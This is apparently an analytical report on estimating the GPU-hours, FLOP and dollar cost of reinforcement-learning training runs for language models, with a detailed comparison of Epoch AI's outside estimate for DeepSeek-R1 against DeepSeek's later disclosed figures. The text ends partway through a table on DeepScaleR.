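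Scores are an even weaker guide to total compute. On Khatri and colleagues' standard curve, a run has made 90% of its eventual gain after about 8,000 GPU-hours and 99% after about 28,000. If the starting pass rate is 0.4, the pass rates at these two points differ by only 0.019, which is within the margin of error for the ceiling. One run could therefore use 3.5 times as much compute as another and have a score that is hard to tell apart. Training recipes also have different ceilings, and Khatri and colleagues stress in their conference slides that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. A large run with a bad recipe may therefore score worse than a much smaller run with a better one.

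## From computation to GPU-hours and dollars

Converting FLOP into GPU-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. On it, the 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the worked example would take about 780 GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and 7,800 at 3%. Epoch AI puts utilisation in large-scale training at 30% to 40%, but notes that RL could differ. Utilisation in RL is usually lower, mainly because generation uses the hardware inefficiently.

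### Why generation makes poor use of a chip

The speed at which a GPU can read the weights from memory limits generation. At 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes and the forward pass performs two operations with it, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so generating a single rollout uses at most about 0.3% of the GPU's peak compute rate. Generating 64 rollouts together, sharing each read of the weights, raises the limit to about 21%.

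In practice the limit is lower, because the GPU also has to read each rollout's own KV cache. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case with 64 simultaneous requests, where the GPU performs only about 11 operations per byte. When this workload uses 80% of the memory bandwidth on Nvidia's H20, it uses 12% of the chip's peak FLOP/s. The H20 is made for the Chinese market and has fast memory but limited computing power. An H100 has about eight times as much computing power per unit of bandwidth, so the same workload would reach only about 1.5% of its peak.

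Measured utilisation is similarly low. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports 3% to 10% for batched generation with audio language models on an H100, and 0.1% for one of these models without batching.

### The KV cache limits how many rollouts fit

Larger batches would help, but memory limits their size. *DORA* (2026) notes that the memory used by the weights and the KV cache caps how many rollouts a system can generate at once.

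In the 6.4-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, standard attention stores about 0.5 megabytes per token. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights take up 13 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 16 rollouts of 8,000 tokens or four of 32,000. In both cases the GPU reads nearly all of its memory to add one token to each rollout, which takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds. The GPU therefore generates about 670 tokens per second with the shorter rollouts and 170 with the longer ones.

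Quadrupling rollout length thus quadruples the GPU time per generated token and multiplies the GPU time per rollout by 16, while the FLOP per rollout grow only 5.7 times. Once the cache fills the memory, generation time can grow quadratically with length even where computation grows much closer to linearly. Models that share or compress the cache, as DeepSeek-V3 does, can fit more rollouts in memory and generate them faster.

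Large models need many GPUs for the same reason. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), four Nvidia B300 GPUs can hold its 16-bit weights and a cache of only 213,000 tokens, enough for two 100,000-token rollouts. Eight GPUs have room for 11.7 million tokens, 55 times as many.

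Context length has a large effect on how many tokens a given stock of chips can generate. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in its study of inference capacity could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from the same type of model, depending on request length.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

A synchronous system finishes every rollout in a batch before it updates the weights, so the slowest rollout holds up all the GPUs. In an agent task that *ROSE* (2026) profiled, three-quarters of rollouts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase. *Heddle* (2026) found that the longest rollout of a coding agent took more than four times as long as the median.

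The last few rollouts also leave most of the hardware idle. In *BatchGen* (2026), finishing the last eight or fewer sequences, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took 30% to 80% of generation time, with an average of at most half a sequence per GPU. Extra GPUs do little to speed up a single long answer because the model generates its tokens one after another. They help more in agent tasks, where the model also processes long tool results. In *ROSE*, adding GPUs cut generation time from 607 to 435 seconds.

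Systems can avoid part of this waste by starting a new rollout whenever one finishes. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, gives a mean rollout length of 14,628 tokens under a cap of 32K, so without this technique up to 54% of the generation compute would have been wasted.

*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses in synchronous training on two tasks, each with two hardware setups. Idle GPUs accounted for 13% to 30% of GPU-hours and shrinking batches for another 2.5% to 10%. Switching the GPUs between generation and training took up to 3.6%. Overall, the runs reached 57% to 83% of the best possible throughput. This optimum assumes that the training phase is already fully efficient and that generation runs as fast as memory allows, so a run could reach 83% of it and still use only a small share of the chips' peak FLOP.

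One system lets idle GPUs start calculating updates from finished rollouts while others are still running, but changes the weights only when all are done. This made training up to 1.36 times faster without using rollouts from old weights.

### Asynchronous training and stale data

Most large systems go further and let generation continue while the weights change, so that updates don't have to wait for the slowest rollouts. DeepSeek now trains this way for nearly all its RL tasks (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026)). In Beam's RL run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. In one update out of five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

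After each update, the generators copy the new weights directly from the trainer's memory and from one another, and each pauses to check them. Beam's 16-bit weights occupy 934 gibibytes, and the run used up to 8,576 GPUs for generation. Rollouts in progress continue with the new weights but keep their old KV cache until the current turn ends. The system then processes the whole conversation again. Partly because of this reprocessing, newly processed input tokens outnumbered generated tokens for much of the run, even though more than 94% of the input came from the cache.

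In asynchronous training, the trainer learns from stale data, meaning rollouts generated by older versions of the model. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing a larger lag slows early learning. *GAC* (2026) tested a lag of 16 updates on an 8-billion-parameter model. Synchronous training averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks, while existing methods for handling stale data scored four to five points lower. The paper's own method, which adjusts the gradients, averaged 53.7%. Ordinary GRPO collapsed with a lag of 32.

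The number of updates is only a rough measure of staleness, because the model changes more per update at a higher learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the lag and the learning rate together. In Beam's run, tokens were five versions old on average when the trainer used them, and training stayed stable.

A cost estimate has to weigh the speed gain against any loss of learning. If asynchronous training doubles the number of rollouts per hour but the model learns half as much from each, the run needs the same GPU-hours and twice the FLOP.

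Asynchronous systems still have idle time. In the GLM-5 run by Chen and colleagues, which allowed a lag of up to 16 updates, the trainer spent 74% of the time waiting. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per step by 21% to 22% in long-reasoning runs by moving rollouts between GPUs and stopping unfinished ones once their group had enough finished answers.

### Measured shares and utilisation

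Generation is usually the largest part of an RL run, measured in time or GPUs. It took nearly 70% of elapsed time in *EfficientRollout* (2026), over 70% in *ROSE* and 60% to 80% in *BatchGen*. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it took up to 70% of computing resources at a cap of 16K tokens. Beam's run used 3.9 to 5.4 generation GPUs for every training GPU, so about 80% to 84% of its GPUs were for generation.

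*Olmo 3* compares the compute used for generation and training, counting only the time its training GPUs were busy. The 7-billion-parameter model used seven machines for generation and two for training, and the trainer was busy about a quarter of the time, so the paper estimates that generation used 14 times as much compute as training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, which used 20 machines for generation and eight for training, the paper reports a factor of about five, but the same calculation gives ten.

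"Compute" here means GPU time. Generation takes a third as many FLOP as learning when the trainer uses every token once. If it also takes 10 to 14 times as much GPU time, utilisation would be 30 to 42 times lower during generation than during learning. The gap would be somewhat smaller if the system discarded many rollouts.

Published utilisation figures are easy to misread because they often cover only the trainer. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that the figure from the verl framework covers weight updates but not generation. *ThunderSync* (2026) includes the time the trainer spends waiting for rollouts, which lowers the figure, but leaves out the FLOP and GPUs used to generate those rollouts.

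Chen and colleagues' run on Qwen3-235B allows a rough estimate of utilisation for a whole system. Its 64 training GPUs ran at 10.5% utilisation. Generation would take a third as many FLOP as learning, or five-sixths as many if the discarded rollouts were as long as the others. Utilisation across all 256 GPUs would then be 3.5% to 4.8%, or 2.5% to 3.4% if the 10.5% excludes waiting time.

Supervised training can achieve much higher GPU utilization. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on the multilingual model Evon, gives 31% to 32% for fine-tuning on written examples. But even pretraining can fall well below 30%, as Beam's did.

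| Work | Utilisation | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, supervised fine-tuning | 31% to 32% | Steady running |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pretraining | 21% | Steady running |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, later training at 512K tokens | 7.7% | Omits attention FLOP |
| Chen and colleagues, RL | 10.5% | Trainer only |
| Chen and colleagues, RL | About 2.5% to 5% | Whole system, estimated above |

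Utilization measured during steady running excludes time lost to crashes and restarts. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours, and restarted 103 times. At 6N FLOP per token, training on its 23.8 trillion tokens used 13% of the FLOP the chips could have performed in that time, compared with 21% during steady running.

Low utilisation can also mean that the stage with more GPU-hours uses fewer FLOP. Beam's RL campaign used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or up to 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. The report doesn't give utilisation for RL, but if it were 3%, RL would have used about half as many FLOP as pretraining.

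### From FLOP to dollars

Once the FLOP count is known, the cost depends on GPU utilisation and the hourly price. At $2 per GPU-hour, the worked example costs about $1,600 at 30% utilisation and $15,600 at 3%.

A single utilisation figure for the whole run hides the difference between the generation and learning phases. Generation accounts for 2.1 × 10²⁰ of the 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table holds utilisation at 30% for learning, varies it only for generation, and excludes idle time.

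| Utilisation in generation | GPU-hours, generation | GPU-hours, learning | Overall utilisation | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 583 | 583 | 20% | $2,300 |
| 3% | 1,944 | 583 | 9% | $5,100 |
| 1% | 5,833 | 583 | 4% | $12,800 |

At 3%, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP but 77% of the GPU-hours, which is close to the shares that systems papers report. Doubling the trainer's speed would then cut total GPU-hours by 12%, while doubling the speed of generation would cut them by 38%.

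In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) use this forward method with ranges instead of single values. They assume $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. For RL utilisation, the main text gives 5% to 20%, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. With these prices, the worked example would cost between $1,750 and $14,000 using the main text's utilisation range, and between $3,500 and $70,000 using the appendix's.

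### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Developers sometimes publish GPU-hours instead, and an estimate then has to work backwards. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its reasoning model Llama-Nemotron Ultra. This stage raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 60.4% to 72.5% (*Llama-Nemotron*, 2025). Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

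At 3% the result is 1.5 × 10²². For a model with 253 billion parameters and k = 8, the first figure implies about 75 billion tokens and the second 7.5 billion, so a published token count would help to decide between them. Precision adds some uncertainty, because Nvidia generated rollouts with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak throughput.

Epoch AI concluded that RL took less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model, Llama 3.1 405B. This holds at either utilisation, with shares of about 0.4% and 0.04%. The dollar cost is $280,000 (140,000 GPU-hours at $2 each) regardless of utilisation. When a run's FLOP and GPU-hours are both available, as for DeepSeek-R1, utilisation can be calculated from them, and a result above 100% would indicate an error.

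### From token prices to dollars

A third method ignores hardware and uses the price customers pay for a model's output. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) used xAI's price for Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens. They argue that this price is the opportunity cost of RL, because the developer could have sold the same computing capacity to customers.

Mechanize, a company that builds reinforcement learning tasks, put the average agent rollout at about 100,000 tokens in August 2025 and expected it to reach 500,000 within a year. At 500,000 tokens, one rollout costs $7.50 and a group of 64 rollouts costs $480. Using the task five times across research and production runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize therefore argues that developers should spend thousands of dollars on building each task. As a builder of such tasks, it would benefit if developers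 agreed.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives much lower figures in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*. He guesses that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that each task takes 100 to 1,000 rollouts, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. In the discussion of his post, he says Erdil and colleagues overstate what developers will soon spend on the average RL environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

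Several assumptions raise the $2,400 estimate. Erdil and colleagues attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but the R1 paper reports 16, and using that figure would reduce the total to $600. API prices include a profit margin. The calculation also charges every token in a transcript at the output price, although much of an agent's transcript is tool output, which the model reads but doesn't generate. However, the API price covers only generation, so the estimate leaves out the weight update, which takes about three times as many FLOP as generation.

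The forward method can produce either side's figure. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a rollout of 500,000 tokens, generation and learning take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at k = 8, excluding attention. At $2 per GPU-hour on a chip with the H100's peak throughput, this costs about $7.40 at 3% utilisation and $0.74 at 30%. The disagreement could therefore come largely from differences in utilisation or model size.

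Reflection counted more than 80 million rollouts in Beam's production jobs and more than 100 million in the whole campaign. Dividing 7.1 million GPU-hours by these totals gives four to five GPU-minutes per rollout. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, the average rollout would cost less than $0.50. This is some evidence for Greenblatt's range for an average rollout with a model of Beam's size. It is weaker evidence for the hardest agent tasks, because the totals include maths and coding problems that don't need a long series of tool calls.

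Token-based estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same raw computing capacity could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### What quoted dollars leave out

A quoted training cost usually covers only the run that produced the released model. The Evon report lists 763 GPU-hours for its RL run, or about $1,500 at $2 per GPU-hour. The report's GPU-hour counts exclude tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the pretraining of the Nvidia model that Evon builds on. Before RL, Evon's developers had used about 52,000 GPU-hours for further pretraining and fine-tuning, so $1,500 would not have been enough to produce the model.

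The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million, which covers GPU rental but not salaries or failed experiments. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. Those totals would be just as misleading if quoted as V3's cost, because DeepSeek shared the GPUs with its parent hedge fund, and the two used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

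Denain and Wu estimated what share of a company's spending on research and development (R&D) compute goes to the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from their FLOP counts. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
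|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

By these shares, a company that spends $1 million on final runs spends $4.4 million to $10.4 million on R&D compute in total, plus salaries. The rest of the compute budget pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

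The estimates are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final runs, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models reduces final runs' share of MiniMax's total spending to about 12%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes research on those models.

The ratios also cover all of a company's models over about a year, so they do not give the development cost of any particular RL run. They measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

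## DeepSeek-R1: an outside estimate and the later disclosure

DeepSeek-R1 is a rare case in which an outsider estimated the cost of an RL run and the developer later published the real figures. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 without giving the cost of its RL training. Soon afterwards, Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, estimated that cost at about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek published the run's settings, GPU-hours and cost. For the main RL phase, Erdil had overestimated the number of rollouts by a factor of about 100 but the cost by a factor of only five.

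### Erdil's estimate

Some people suspected at the time that DeepSeek had understated its training costs. Erdil found this implausible and set out to show that a low figure was consistent with the known facts. He focused on R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3.

| Input | Value | Where Erdil got it |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 8,000 | Graphs in DeepSeek's January paper |
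| Prompts per step (B) | 1,024 | Earlier DeepSeek work |
| Rollouts per prompt (G) | 64 | Earlier DeepSeek work |
| Mean rollout length (L) | 4,000 tokens | A graph in the January paper |
| Active parameters (N) | 37 billion | DeepSeek-V3's published design |
| FLOP per parameter per token (k) | 8 | 4 for generation, 4 for the backward pass |

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 ≈ 524 million rollouts

524 million × 4,000 ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens

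2.1 trillion × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Erdil gives the total as 6.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations. To convert this to dollars, he assumes that RL would use the chips as efficiently as V3's pretraining did, which he puts at 23% of the H800's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. That implies about 490,000 GPU-hours, or just under $1 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

He warned that DeepSeek had not published B and G, which he called the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. He wrote that B could easily have been 512, which would halve the cost. R1 also went through a second phase of RL, which might have cost as much as the first. He still estimated $1 million for everything after V3, and thought this was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

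Erdil checked the result in two ways. The first used DeepSeek's price for V3's output. At the full price of $1.10 per million tokens, 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million, which he treated as an upper limit on the cost of generation. At the discounted price of about $0.30, they would cost $600,000, which is roughly in line with his estimate once the cost of learning is added.

The second check was whether the training run would take a practical amount of time. At 4,000 tokens each, 8,000 rounds of generation require 32 million tokens in sequence. At around 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, this would take seven to eight days, which is practical.

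Neither check could have exposed a mistake in B or G. The price check starts from the same 2 trillion tokens as the estimate. The time check leaves out the number of rollouts, because rollouts in the same round run in parallel.

### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published its figures alongside the *Nature* article by Guo and colleagues and in the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1*. Each step used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, for a batch of 512 rollouts. The R1-Zero run lasted 10,400 steps and used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours.

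| R1-Zero | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Prompts per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | About 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | About $1 million | $202,000 |

DeepSeek then spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating data for fine-tuning and 41,000 on R1 itself, which brings the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. Erdil's estimate of $1 million was 3.4 times this total. The dollar figures are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, like the company's figures for V3.

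DeepSeek trained R1 from the pretrained V3 rather than from R1-Zero. It first fine-tuned V3 on thousands of examples adapted from R1-Zero's reasoning. It then ran a stage of RL, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples and finished with another 1,700 steps of RL. Together, these stages took 40% as many GPU-hours as training R1-Zero.

The cost table does not make clear whether the 41,000 GPU-hours include fine-tuning, but fine-tuning would change the total very little. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and two or three passes over them at the speed of V3's pretraining would take roughly 1,600 to 2,300 GPU-hours. A small inconsistency in R1's reported training time makes a larger difference. DeepSeek gives the time as about four days, or roughly 80 hours, and the table uses 80 hours. Four full days is 96 hours, which would add about 8,000 GPU-hours and $16,000.

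### How long the rollouts were

Converting rollouts to tokens requires the mean response length, which DeepSeek shows only as a curve on a graph. From that curve, Erdil estimated that responses averaged about 4,000 tokens over the first 8,000 steps and reached about 8,000 tokens near the end of that period. As its responses grew longer, R1-Zero checked its work more often. For example, it almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more often after step 8,000.

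Around step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The model's performance and average response length then jumped, which the company attributes to the higher cap. The jump suggests that many rollouts had been reaching the old cap. If one in ten had, the change could immediately raise the mean by up to about 3,300 tokens.

Erdil's average therefore covers only the part of the run before the jump. Suppose the mean was 4,000 tokens up to step 8,200. If the remaining 2,200 steps averaged 8,000 tokens, the mean for the whole run would be about 4,800. If they averaged 16,000, it would be about 6,500. They would have to average about 23,000 to bring it up to 8,000. The true mean for the whole run is probably between 4,000 and 8,000, and more likely in the lower half of that range than at the top.

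Erdil's reading of 8,000 tokens for the later part of the run looks reasonable when compared with the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek collected most of the reasoning examples from a checkpoint of R1 after its first RL stage, which had a cap of 32,768 tokens. The maths examples average about 6,100 tokens and the coding examples 7,400. The comparison is rough because these responses come from a different model and DeepSeek kept only correct and readable ones.

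### The implied utilisation

The FLOP and the GPU-hours are both known, so utilisation can be calculated. The table keeps Erdil's k of 8. Denain and Wu give the H800's peak as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision.

| Mean length | Tokens | FLOP | Utilisation, 16-bit peak | Utilisation, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 21 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.8% | 1.2% |
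| 6,500 | 35 billion | 1.0 × 10²² | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 8,000 | 43 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 3.5% | 2.3% |

A k of 8 is probably too low for this run because it leaves out the reference model's pass, which DeepSeek's objective required, and the update's forward pass. Adding both raises k to 12 and makes the range 2.6% to 5.3% of the 16-bit peak, or 1.7% to 3.5% of the 8-bit peak.

Erdil had considered utilisation figures this low and rejected them as unrealistic. He calculated that RL would take as many GPU-hours as pretraining only if its utilisation were five times worse, or around 5%. Measured against the 8-bit peak, as in his estimate, R1-Zero's utilisation was well below 5%. He was still right that RL was much cheaper than pretraining, because the run did far less computation than he thought.

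Low utilisation is unsurprising, since DeepSeek alternated between generation and training on the same GPUs and had to wait for the longest rollouts. A round of 8,192 rollouts also gave each of the 512 GPUs only 16 on average, and fewer as rollouts finished. R1-Zero fits the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges for RL, which comes from their appendix, much better than the higher one.

### Whether a step was an update or a whole round

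All these figures depend on what DeepSeek meant by a step. DeepSeek writes that "each rollout generates 8,192 outputs", using "rollout" to mean a whole round of generation. The trainer splits these outputs into 16 batches of 512. If the 10,400 steps were rounds and not weight updates, the run would have produced 16 times as many outputs.

| | A step is one update | A step is a whole round |
|---|---|---|
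| Outputs generated | 5.3 million | 85 million |
| Questions used, counting repeats | 333,000 | 5.3 million |
| Dataset size implied by 1.6 epochs | 208,000 | 3.3 million |
| Average time per round | 18 minutes | 69 seconds |
| Utilisation at 4,000 tokens, 16-bit peak | 1.8% | 28% |
| Utilisation at 8,000 tokens, 16-bit peak | 3.5% | 56% |

The captions in both versions of the paper define a training step as "a single policy update operation", which settles most of the doubt. Each step has 32 questions and a batch of 512, according to the text.

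The timing supports the same conclusion. If outputs average 4,000 tokens, generating one of average length at 50 tokens per second takes 80 seconds, which is more than the 69 seconds available for a whole round. The longest outputs would take many times as long, and the round also has to include the trainer's updates. DeepSeek sped up generation by having the model predict several tokens at a time, but that is unlikely to make up the difference.

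If a step is an update, the run had 650 rounds, which is consistent with the total of 198 hours. At the same speed, an output that reaches the cap of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes, and one that reaches 65,536 takes about 22. If at least one output reached the cap in every round, generation would have taken about 143 hours, leaving 55 for everything else.

The number of epochs, or passes through the dataset, does not quite fit either reading. DeepSeek says the 10,400 steps made up 1.6 epochs, which would mean a dataset of about 208,000 questions if each step used 32. But it lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions in its description of the RL data, covering maths, coding, science and logic. Adding the 66,000 general prompts, which DeepSeek says it added for R1, gives 146,000. With 80,000 questions, the run would have lasted 4.2 epochs. R1-Zero may have used a larger dataset than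 the one in the table, but DeepSeek does not explain the difference in either version of the paper.

The mismatch is far worse for whole rounds, which would require 3.3 million questions. It does not affect the FLOP estimate, which depends on the number of outputs, not on how often questions repeat.

### How the errors cancelled

Erdil's B was 32 times too high, his G was four times too high, and his number of steps was 23% too low, so his count of rollouts was 98 times too high. If the mean rollout length was 4,000 tokens, as he thought, he overstated the computation by the same factor of 98. He also overstated the speed of the hardware by a factor of 20, because he assumed 23% utilisation when the real figure was about 1.2%. The two errors partly cancelled, so his cost was only five times too high. If the rollouts were longer than 4,000 tokens, both errors were smaller, but his cost was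 still five times too high.

The error in B may come from an ambiguous term. Erdil took the values from DeepSeek's earlier work on maths, which gives a "training batch size" of 1,024 with 64 outputs per question. Erdil read 1,024 as the number of questions, but in the R1 paper DeepSeek uses the same term for the number of outputs. If it did so in the earlier work, the batch contained only 16 questions.

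If Erdil had assumed 16 questions per step, he would have counted 8.2 million rollouts, about 1.5 times the real number, and his estimate of the computation would have been much more accurate. But his cost estimate would have been less accurate, because at 23% utilisation it would have come to roughly $16,000, about a thirteenth of what DeepSeek reported.

The R1-Zero run cost $202,000 for between 21 and 43 billion tokens, or $4.70 to $9.50 per million tokens. That includes learning as well as generation, but it is still at least four times the $1.10 per million that he had used as an upper limit for generation. A price for serving customers is a doubtful upper limit on what a developer pays to generate rollouts, because customers' requests can share the hardware in large, steady batches, while an RL run has to wait for its last few rollouts.

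Erdil's estimate of the run's duration was close, but largely by coincidence. He calculated seven to eight days, and the run took a little over eight. He had assumed 8,000 rounds on 2,048 GPUs, with each round lasting as long as an average rollout. The actual run had 650 rounds on 512 GPUs, and each round lasted at least as long as its longest rollout.

### RL's share of R1's training

RL's share of R1's training compute depends heavily on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

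| What is compared | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero, FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | V3's pretraining | 19% |
| R1-Zero, FLOP at k = 8 | 6.3 × 10²¹ to 1.3 × 10²² | V3's pretraining | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| R1-Zero, GPU-hours | 101,000 | V3's pretraining | 3.8% |
| R1-Zero, data creation and R1, GPU-hours | 147,000 | V3's full training | 5.3% |
| R1 alone, GPU-hours | 41,000 | V3's pretraining | 1.5% |

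Khatri and colleagues round R1-Zero's time to 100,000 GPU-hours and call it 3.75% of pretraining compute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts post-training at about 5% of R1's overall compute, based on all 147,000 GPU-hours. Both figures are correct as shares of GPU time, but as shares of FLOP they are more than ten times too high at a mean length of 4,000 tokens and a k of 8. Even at a mean length of 8,000 tokens and a k of 12, R1-Zero's share of FLOP would be only about 0.6%.

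The total in the last row of the table depends on which runs are counted. Only the final 41,000 hours trained R1's own weights. The 101,000 hours spent on R1-Zero count towards R1 because R1-Zero's outputs supplied the first fine-tuning examples and DeepSeek needed the run to find out that the method worked. The figure is 1.5% for training R1's weights alone and at least 5.3% for the whole project.

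Erdil's higher figure spread before DeepSeek published its own. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) repeats the estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and 2 trillion tokens, puts the compute at about 20% of V3's pretraining, and uses these figures as a possible baseline for OpenAI's o1 in a forecast of RL's growth. It also lists R1 as one of two models with more than 10²³ FLOP of RL. DeepSeek's settings imply that R1-Zero used at most a fifth of 10²³ FLOP.

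Erdil's article still gives the $1 million estimate, and Epoch AI has not added a correction. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI six months after the disclosure, do not revisit R1's cost.

### The $294,000 headline

The $294,000 is the cost of turning an existing model, V3, into R1, though news outlets mostly reported it as the cost of training R1. Adding the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 brings the total for the training runs to about $5.9 million, some 20 times as much.

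Reuters compared the $294,000 figure with a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundational models had cost much more than $100 million. Its report, which CTV News published as *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* (2025), does not mention the cost of V3. Readers would therefore compare the last stage of DeepSeek's training with an OpenAI figure that presumably includes pretraining. The report also gives R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $82,000, which is less than $294,000 mainly because the report omits the 198 hours for R1-Zero.

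Other outlets did mention the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) explains that the $294,000 is in addition to about $6 million for V3, although its subheading still gives $300,000 as the cost of making the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* (2025) notes that this figure excludes V3 and cites estimates of V3's cost ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates are far above DeepSeek's own figure for V3, perhaps because they cover more than the final training run.

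ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* (2025) gave the boldest reading of the $294,000 figure. It concluded that DeepSeek had disproved a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that building a new model could one day cost more than $100 billion. The article does mention the $6 million for the base model, but the cost of one finished model, with or without its base, is weak evidence about what companies will later spend on much larger ones.

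Even $5.9 million covers only successful runs at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, and the cost table leaves those experiments out. It also omits the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, the reward models that scored helpfulness and safety, the researchers' salaries, and the work of the annotators who rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more readable style.

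## Comparing the cost of training methods

On 10 February 2025, a Berkeley team released DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The team started from one of the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and used RL to raise its score on the 2024 AIME from 28.8% to 43.1%, above the 40.0% of OpenAI's o1-preview. Luo, Tan and colleagues report that the RL training took 3,800 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s and cost $4,500. They estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's experiments on a model of this size would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, or 18.42 times as many.

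### The 70,000-hour baseline

The baseline is an R1-style run with a cap of at least 32K tokens and about 8,000 steps. Luo and colleagues write that they "found" it takes this long, but they almost certainly extrapolated. At the roughly $1.18 per GPU-hour they paid, the run would have cost $83,000. It would have taken three months on 32 GPUs, the most they used for DeepScaleR, but DeepSeek had released R1 only three weeks before DeepScaleR came out. The DeepScaleR repository (2025) has training scripts for caps of 2K, 4K, 8K, 16K and 24K tokens but none for 32K.

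The 18.42 is therefore a rounded estimate divided by a reported cost, and it is much less precise than its four digits suggest.

### Where the saving comes from

The DeepScaleR team started with a cap of 8K tokens and raised it twice. The settings below come from Hugging Face's model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*.

| Cap | Steps | Prompts × group size | Rollouts | GPUs | AIME score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
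| 8K | 1,040 | 128 × 8 | 1.06 million | 8 | 33% |
| 16K | 480 | 128 × 16 | 0.98 million | 32 | 38% |
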